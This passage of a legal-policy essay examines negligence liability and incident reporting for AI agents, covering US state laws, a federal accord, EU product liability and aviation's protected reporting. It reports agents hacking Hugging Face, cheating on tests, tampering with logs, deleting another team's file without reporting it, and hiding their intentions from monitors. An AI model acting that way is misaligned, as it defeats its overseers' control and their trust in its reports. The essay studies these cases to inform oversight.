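| Don't retaliate against employees who report dangers | The legislature, which thereby makes poor care easier to discover |
| Hire an independent auditor (Illinois only) | The auditor judges whether the company complied, not whether its framework was adequate |

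Legislators in California and New York considered stricter duties. California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing mass casualties and similar harms. In judging that care, a court could have considered how good a developer's safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with other developers' protocols. The governor vetoed the bill, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final version replaced much of that text with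 wording like California's.

California and New York both declare in the preambles to their statutes that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The declaration imposes no duty, but a lawyer could quote it to show that the legislature expected companies to do more than publish documents.

The laws might not cover the blackout at all. Its two hundred deaths exceed their threshold of 50, but the laws count a risk as catastrophic only if it comes from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that misreads its sensors and disables the safety limits hasn't clearly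 done any of these. Unless a court decided that the agent had evaded its operator's control, the company could lawfully publish a framework that never mentioned the standard test. The families, like the owner of the sheep, would then be unable to rely on the statute.

Even when the laws apply, the penalties are small. If the company's framework had promised the $5 million test from the earlier example, the maximum penalty for skipping it once would be $1 million. A company that cared only about the penalty would skip the test, even in New York or Illinois after an earlier violation. Possible damages to victims would be a much stronger reason to run it.

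### What the Illinois audit would record

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the annual audit as the main way Illinois goes further than the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents.

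The law requires the company to follow its framework, and the auditor's report must describe any material departure from this or the law's other requirements and explain the reasons for it. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. If the company in version B had promised to run the test, a competent auditor would probably find that it hadn't, possibly before anyone died. The audit would be much less useful if the framework had never mentioned the test, because a company can pass by faithfully following a poor framework.

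The public will see only a redacted copy of the audit report and a summary. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so victims' lawyers could ask a court to order its disclosure. An audit can also change how a case is classified. If managers learn from the report that their engineers skipped a test, and they leave the model running anyway, the case moves from version B towards version C, in which managers knew of the danger. Some companies may therefore prefer auditors who write cautiously.

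### Using a company's promises against it

The three laws leave ordinary negligence claims intact. Each states that its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies. A family that can't sue a developer for violating the RAISE Act can still sue for negligence and cite the violation in its argument.

It is less clear whether breaking a framework would count as negligence per se. The statutes order companies to follow their frameworks, and frameworks are meant to protect people from catastrophic risk. But the company wrote the standard, so a judge can't assume it expresses the legislature's view of reasonable care. Two legislatures also expressly refused to create a right to sue, and a judge might think negligence per se would let victims get around that refusal. The case for negligence per se would be stronger for a duty that the legislature itself defined, such as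 the deadline for reporting an incident, but a late report seldom causes the original harm.

A framework could still be strong evidence. If a company writes that its agents might disable safety systems and that it will test for this, it has admitted that the harm was foreseeable and that a practical precaution existed, and implied that it could bear the burden of testing. That covers most of what a plaintiff needs to show under the Hand formula. Frameworks also let a plaintiff compare companies. If four large developers promise a certain test and a fifth doesn't, the fifth will have to explain why.

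Courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what care required, not as the legal standard. New York protects companies whose rules are stricter than the law. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man returning to his seat in the dark fell on another member of the audience. The opera house had guidelines about ushers escorting people to their seats, but the state's highest court held that these went beyond ordinary care and that breaking them couldn't make the opera house liable. The judges didn't want to penalize it for setting itself a higher standard than the law required. An AI developer that broke an ambitious promise could make the same argument, though it would be less convincing if all its competitors had made and kept that promise.

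Companies nevertheless have a good reason to keep their frameworks vague. Suppose one company promises to run the standard test on every new agent before release, and another promises to assess relevant risks as appropriate. If both skip the same test, only the first has clearly broken its promise, even though its promise was more useful. A company can also change its framework. California requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, so a company in a hurry might drop the test first and explain afterwards.

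Companies also have some reasons to write specific frameworks. A company accused of carelessness will want to show the jury a detailed plan that it followed, and wording like "as appropriate" won't help it much. A vague framework will also look poor beside a competitor's specific one. In California and New York, bans on misleading statements already apply or soon will, and a framework that suggests careful testing where there is hardly any could violate them. But these reasons probably matter most to companies that already expect to test carefully. Legislators could specify a few minimum tests for the others, though the tests might soon become outdated. New York's new AI office can require companies to publish more information, but it has no clear authority to prescribe tests.

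### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls were working, and a committee of each board to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law.

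The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met the companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, they agreed on two dates:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how it plans to introduce its controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for the controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

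The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such unexpected access is a fair description of what happened at Hugging Face. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Breaking the accord can't be negligence per se, because the accord isn't a statute, but it could still count against a company in court. Six competitors have agreed that controls and outside audits are practical, so none can easily argue later that such precautions were unheard of or too expensive. If a signatory has no controls in February 2027 and its agents break into somebody's computers, a jury will probably hear about the missed deadline.

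The accord is closer to a test of care than the Illinois audit in one respect, because the auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, not merely whether the company followed its own document. But someone has to define "work", and the minimum standards are internal. Auditors also need standards of their own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers it a giant loophole that nobody has settled who audits the AI auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but the need to check auditors is also why accountants have to meet standards.

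### Federal bills that would override the states

Several proposals in Congress would replace some or all of the state rules. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, two of the lawmakers behind such proposals, backed the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports. The bill is meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

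*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A federal duty of care would require adequate care itself, which none of the three state laws does. But unless Congress or a regulator specified what care required, judges and juries would still have to decide, much as they do now.

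The effect on victims would depend on what Congress overrides. It could displace SB 53 but leave state negligence law alone, or it could displace both, perhaps without saying so plainly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. Federal law barred states from adding "requirements" for medical devices that regulators had approved, and the Supreme Court held that a jury's finding of negligence would be such a requirement. The manufacturer won without having to prove that it had been careful. If Congress used similar words for AI, obeying the federal rules could become a full defence, which obeying a statute normally isn't. That might be tolerable if regulators had examined each model as closely as they examine a new heart device, but it would be hard to justify if they had only checked that a company published a framework.

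### From fault to defect in the European Union

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made negligence easier to prove while leaving each country's fault rules in place. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the claimant showed that the company had breached a duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

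The revised Product Liability Directive became law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

A claimant under this directive must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court therefore examines the agent instead of the engineers' conduct. In the blackout, an agent that switches off the network's safety limits in bad weather would probably be defective in all three versions, whatever tests the company had run. The directive also covers a company that develops a product for its own use, so the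 fact that nobody had sold the agent wouldn't be a problem for the European families, as it is under American law.

The directive also helps claimants with proof. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They also presume one if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. That last presumption resembles negligence per se, which also requires the harm to be the kind the rule was meant to prevent, the condition on which the sheep owner's claim failed. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

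The company's care becomes relevant again through a defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company might succeed in version A, where no available test would have found the fault, but it would fail in version B, where the standard test would have revealed it. The results would then match those of negligence law, but the company would have to prove that nobody could have found the defect, not just that a reasonable company wouldn't have. The directive also allows countries to exclude this defence, and where they do, the company would have to pay in version A too.

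The public may learn less about the company's conduct from a judgment under the directive. The families in version B could win by proving that the agent malfunctioned, without anyone establishing who had skipped the test or why. The directive also compensates only people, and mainly for death, injury and damage to private property. A factory that lost a week's production would still have to prove fault under national law, without the help the withdrawn directive would have given.

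## What changes in safety research and incident reporting

Statutes and safety frameworks mostly let companies decide what counts as adequate care, so a court has to learn from other sources what a careful company could have done, and often nobody knows yet. Safety researchers could find out by studying precautions as closely as they study failures.

A finding of negligence requires establishing whether developers knew of a danger, which precautions against it existed, how burdensome each would have been, and how much each would have reduced the probability of harm. The last two are B and P₀ − P₁ in the marginal form of the Hand formula. The coding form for incidents records much the same information about one organisation after the harm, but researchers can measure these things beforehand and for many systems at once.

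### From failures to precautions

Some research on AI agents covers only whether a developer could have foreseen the harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints from users about agents that misbehaved. Software sorted them by behaviour and severity, and labelled 622 as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, but there are so many that a developer can hardly claim it never imagined an agent destroying a user's work. The labels don't cover whether the developer could have made the agent ask first, or how much that would have slowed the agent down.

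*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes much closer to what a court would need. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 transcripts for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Without any warning, the cheating rate was 33.0%. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate to 8.5%. Adding a few sentences takes almost no effort, so a developer that left them out would struggle to defend the omission.

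For four models, however, the instructions increased cheating, so a careful developer would have to try them on its own model first. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, which is probably more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents cheat in 330 of 1,000 runs and probe the infrastructure in 30 of those. If the instructions cut cheating to 85 runs but 60 of them involve probing, a single cheating rate would show a fall of about three-quarters but not the doubling of runs that might end in a break-in.

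Knowing which precautions don't work is also useful. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although they rarely did so when working alone. When agents saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Keeping agents apart, or deleting a cheat before other agents see it, might therefore protect better than marking it as rejected, though keeping them apart would lose some of the benefit of letting them work together.

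Vaid's results came out in November 2026, so it would be unfair to use them to fault OpenAI for the message board its agents used before the Hugging Face break-in in July. A developer that lets a thousand agents share a message board next year will have less of an excuse.

METR compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* before that break-in. No agent on the list took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring, which already exists, could have caught every incident. But monitoring only helps if someone acts on what it finds, and OpenAI staff let the test continue after an alert in June.

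All of these experiments still study machines, which partly addresses Rob Bensinger's worry that talk of carelessness would distract researchers from the AI system.

### Gray Swan's cheating scores

A developer whose agents cheat much more often than another's was not necessarily careless; the difference in cheating rates does not by itself show negligence. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published scores from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

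| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean less. The margin of error puts Claude Opus 5.5 between 1.2% and 7.8%, so it could plausibly be almost as good as GPT-6.2 Sol or almost as bad as Gemini 4 Neon.

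The scores do show that AI agents don't inevitably cheat 62.8% of the time, so a developer whose model cheats that often can't say that every model does. To conclude that the developer could have done better with reasonable care, we'd also need to know how others achieved their low scores and when they learned to. In the tugboat case, the owner was liable partly because anyone could buy a suitable radio. If OpenAI got to 0.8% with a training method that it keeps secret, Google couldn't have bought that method.

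Comparing models from the same developer partly avoids this problem. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, so Google evidently can build a model that cheats much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it may have learned how only after releasing the older model, and negligence depends on what was feasible at the time. The case against Google would be stronger if it already had the better method and chose not to use it to save money, or if it now recommended the older model for unsupervised work without mentioning that it cheats.

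Capability can distort the scores in either direction. A weak model may cheat less because it never notices the shortcut, or more because it can't do the task honestly. Researchers can check for this by also reporting honest successes. Without a warning, Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of their exercises on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of OpenAI's strongest models, so it probably didn't score well merely because it couldn't find the shortcuts.

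The risk also depends on what the model is used for. Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models. A company that uses one to summarise emails gives it few chances to do damage by cheating, and may need only light precautions. A company that lets the same model manage its servers takes a much larger risk, and may itself be the careless party. It could also limit the agent's permissions or require a person to approve deletions. Gray Swan's score measures the agent's behaviour, which is only one of the protections against damage.

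A different test can also change the ranking. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting attackers' hidden instructions (prompt injection). *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in September 2026, found that this earlier version of the best model in the table carried out forbidden attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by version 6.2, or the two tests may measure different things. Either way, care has to be judged separately for each hazard, because a developer can be careful about one hazard but not another.

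Cheating is also hard to count. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures reflect what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model. AISI calls its results lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, which makes the scores harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

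Other comparisons grade the companies instead of the models. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores developers on areas such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Its July 2025 edition covered seven companies and gave the highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. Such an index comes closer to measuring developers' conduct, but it relies heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell the assessors, so a careful company that publishes little can score badly. Company and model comparisons would be more convincing together. If developers that run a certain test also have agents that cheat less, after adjusting for capability, the test becomes a plausible standard of care.

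### When no precaution is good enough

Even under Kouremetis's strictest instructions, eight models passed some exercises by cheating. A developer also can't forbid a trick it hasn't thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) studies this harder problem by planting shortcuts in programming tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. The experiment varies how much the instructions reveal about the shortcut, to test whether instructions also prevent exploits their author didn't anticipate.

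If a hazard is known and no adequate precaution exists, technical research might produce one, but blaming engineers won't. Until then, a careful company has to decide whether to go ahead at all, and researchers can help by measuring how much risk remains after every available safeguard. Negative results are valuable here, even though they give engineers little to install. A paper showing that none of five safeguards works, for example, is strong evidence about whether a reasonable company would have released the system.

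Developers can sometimes learn what they need in a safer way. AISI used other AI models to simulate the entire environment in which it tested GPT-6 Astra, so the attacks could not reach a real computer. A simulation can't reliably show whether an attack would work on real machines, so it wouldn't have replaced the test of hacking skills that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But before anybody gives a model access to a real network, a simulation could reveal that the model tends to attack forbidden targets. If such a check is easy to run, skipping it before a dangerous test may be negligent, even though nobody knows how to remove the tendency.

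### What investigators would need

After an incident, investigators must establish the same facts about one company, which takes evidence that news reports rarely contain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of an incident into system flaws, such as bad training data; features of the context, such as the tools the agent could use; and errors in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request. To find these causes, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools.

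That list covers the AI system more thoroughly than the people managing it. The framework draws on methods from older safety-critical industries, and it describes an aviation scheme with levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* adds more about management, recommending that records be kept of safeguards, accepted risks, later design changes, oversight arrangements and approvals.

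In the power-network blackout, each kind of evidence would settle something different:

| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Logs of the agent's actions and written reasoning | How certain sensor readings led it to disable the safety limits |
| A working copy of the model, with its instructions and training records | Whether any test available at the time would have found the fault, which separates version A from version B |
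| The agent's tools and permissions | Whether it needed the power to disable the limits at all |
| Decision records | Whether anybody knew of the fault before release, which separates version B from version C |

An AI agent's logs can be misleading. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research in which developers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, and the model learned to hide its intentions instead of behaving better. An investigator who reads an innocent-looking log therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model.

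Documents may not be enough to establish the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which thought several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem. An outsider could test that explanation only by running versions of the model with and without each change.

Logs contain users' private conversations, so keeping them creates a privacy risk. They may also be incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that the memory systems of groups of agents may not let anyone trace which agent did what. Automated monitoring also misses things. In one study of generative AI cloud services, people reported 38.3% of incidents before any monitor did, so a company that ignores customer complaints may miss the most important warning even if its logs are perfect.

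Investigators without legal powers see only the evidence a company agrees to show them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days after the Hugging Face break-in. They learned a good deal about the agents. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, explains that within four hours the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it and tried to tamper with logs.

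But OpenAI had defined the relevant period as July 7 to 13, which leaves out every warning its staff received before they resumed testing. Those warnings matter most to whether OpenAI was negligent.

METR has since asked for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's, and a law to compel it if companies refuse. Existing duties to report incidents require far less than that.

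### Why a company might prefer not to know

The main objection to this is that people hide information when they expect blame. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem starts before anything has gone wrong. A company that tests its model for a new danger creates documents that could later help a plaintiff prove that the model causes that harm and that the company knew it. Proof of knowledge can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. The company can also cite its testing as evidence of care, but it may decide that creating no record is safer. Makers of chemicals and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test and report. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regulator for AI developers.

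Liability may discourage the research most likely to reveal unknown hazards. Developers are least tempted to skip standard tests, because skipping one is itself negligent, and most tempted to skip new ones. Suppose an engineer invents a test that no other developer runs. If the company never tries it, a court will probably find no breach, but if the company tries it, finds a serious fault and releases the agent anyway, it has been reckless. The company could fix the fault, but a competitor that never ran the test would avoid that expense.

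Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would be at best a partial solution, because proof of culpability would still increase the damages. Evidence that a model can cause harm would expose its developer to even greater legal risk, since a plaintiff would need little else to win.

Negligence law also brings out information. Claimants must prove carelessness, so they have a reason to look for skipped tests and overruled warnings. Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls that private lawyers' investigations helped to start. Inside a company, a lawyer can argue that following the best testing practices offers some protection against a ruinous verdict, an argument the lawyer couldn't make under strict liability. Fear of negligence claims can make companies investigate less, while the need to prove carelessness can make outsiders investigate more, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

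OpenAI published a good deal despite the risk of being sued. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report came out on the same day as the outside investigators' 91 pages. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. This is weak evidence against the objection, though, because Hugging Face had revealed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its role. The objection is harder to answer for near misses that only the developer knows about.

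Adding a field to a public database that records how much care was taken would probably worry companies only a little, since they can already be sued. It could do more harm to voluntary reporting, because an engineer who describes a near miss and then sees an editor label it careless is unlikely to report another.

### Protected reporting in aviation

For fifty years, aviation has dealt with the problem of sharing warnings about near misses. In December 1974, an airliner flew into a ridge near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

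The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which couldn't punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent violation can't rely on it.

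Safety specialists call the principle behind such schemes a "just culture", a term that the psychologist James Reason popularised in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). A 2014 European Union regulation defines it for aviation as a culture in which organisations don't punish people for decisions that fit their training and experience, but don't tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. The principle protects people who make honest mistakes, including some that a court would call negligent, but not people whose conduct is more culpable. Applying it requires distinguishing between degrees of culpability, which an organisation can't do if it classifies every incident as an accident.

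The best-known evidence that protection works comes from Denmark, which changed its law in 2001 to give people who reported aviation incidents confidentiality and immunity from punishment. Danish air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and in the first year of the new system they filed more than 900. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the protection. A rise in reports also doesn't prove that flying became safer.

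In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found more recorded medication errors where nurses rated their managers and teams more highly. She concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to admit mistakes, not that they made more. The study is small, but it suggests that ranking AI developers by number of reported incidents would be a bad idea, because the most candid developer could come last.

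*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no widely adopted system for reporting AI near misses, and NASA's aviation reporting system would be difficult to copy. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without a name is fairly anonymous. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so anybody in the field could guess which one had 1,200 agents using a secret message board. Protection for people who report would also have to cover dismissal and breach of confidentiality agreements, which threaten an AI engineer more than losing a licence does.

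Even when fear doesn't stop employees from raising concerns, their warnings may fail. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about unmonitored tests, but the tests went ahead. A confidential report to an outside body might still have helped if that body could have warned other developers or a regulator.

### Keeping safety investigations apart from lawsuits

The law can protect a safety report without protecting the company it describes. Airlines still pay damages after crashes, even though under international rules the purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the ban on using NTSB reports in damages suits covers the board's conclusions but not its investigators' separate factual reports. Courts can also still use original evidence, such as Uber's recordings of its drivers.

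Investigators of AI incidents could follow the same rule. Statements engineers make in confidential interviews could not be used in court, but plaintiffs could still obtain test results, alerts and emails from before the incident. The second half of the rule is needed because otherwise a company could keep an embarrassing email from plaintiffs by giving it to the safety investigators first.

Safety investigations would never be completely separate from legal proceedings. Lawyers can use published findings to work out which documents to request, and prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver the year after the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. Engineers who know this may choose their words carefully even if the law protects what they tell investigators. Too much secrecy also does harm, because a family that can't obtain the evidence may never learn that a cheap precaution existed.

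Confidential interviews also wouldn't remove a company's reason to avoid a new test, because plaintiffs could still obtain the results. To address this, Ramakrishnan proposes regulation under which officials or neutral experts would check that developers were properly investigating their risks. If every developer had to run the new test, none could gain an advantage by avoiding it.
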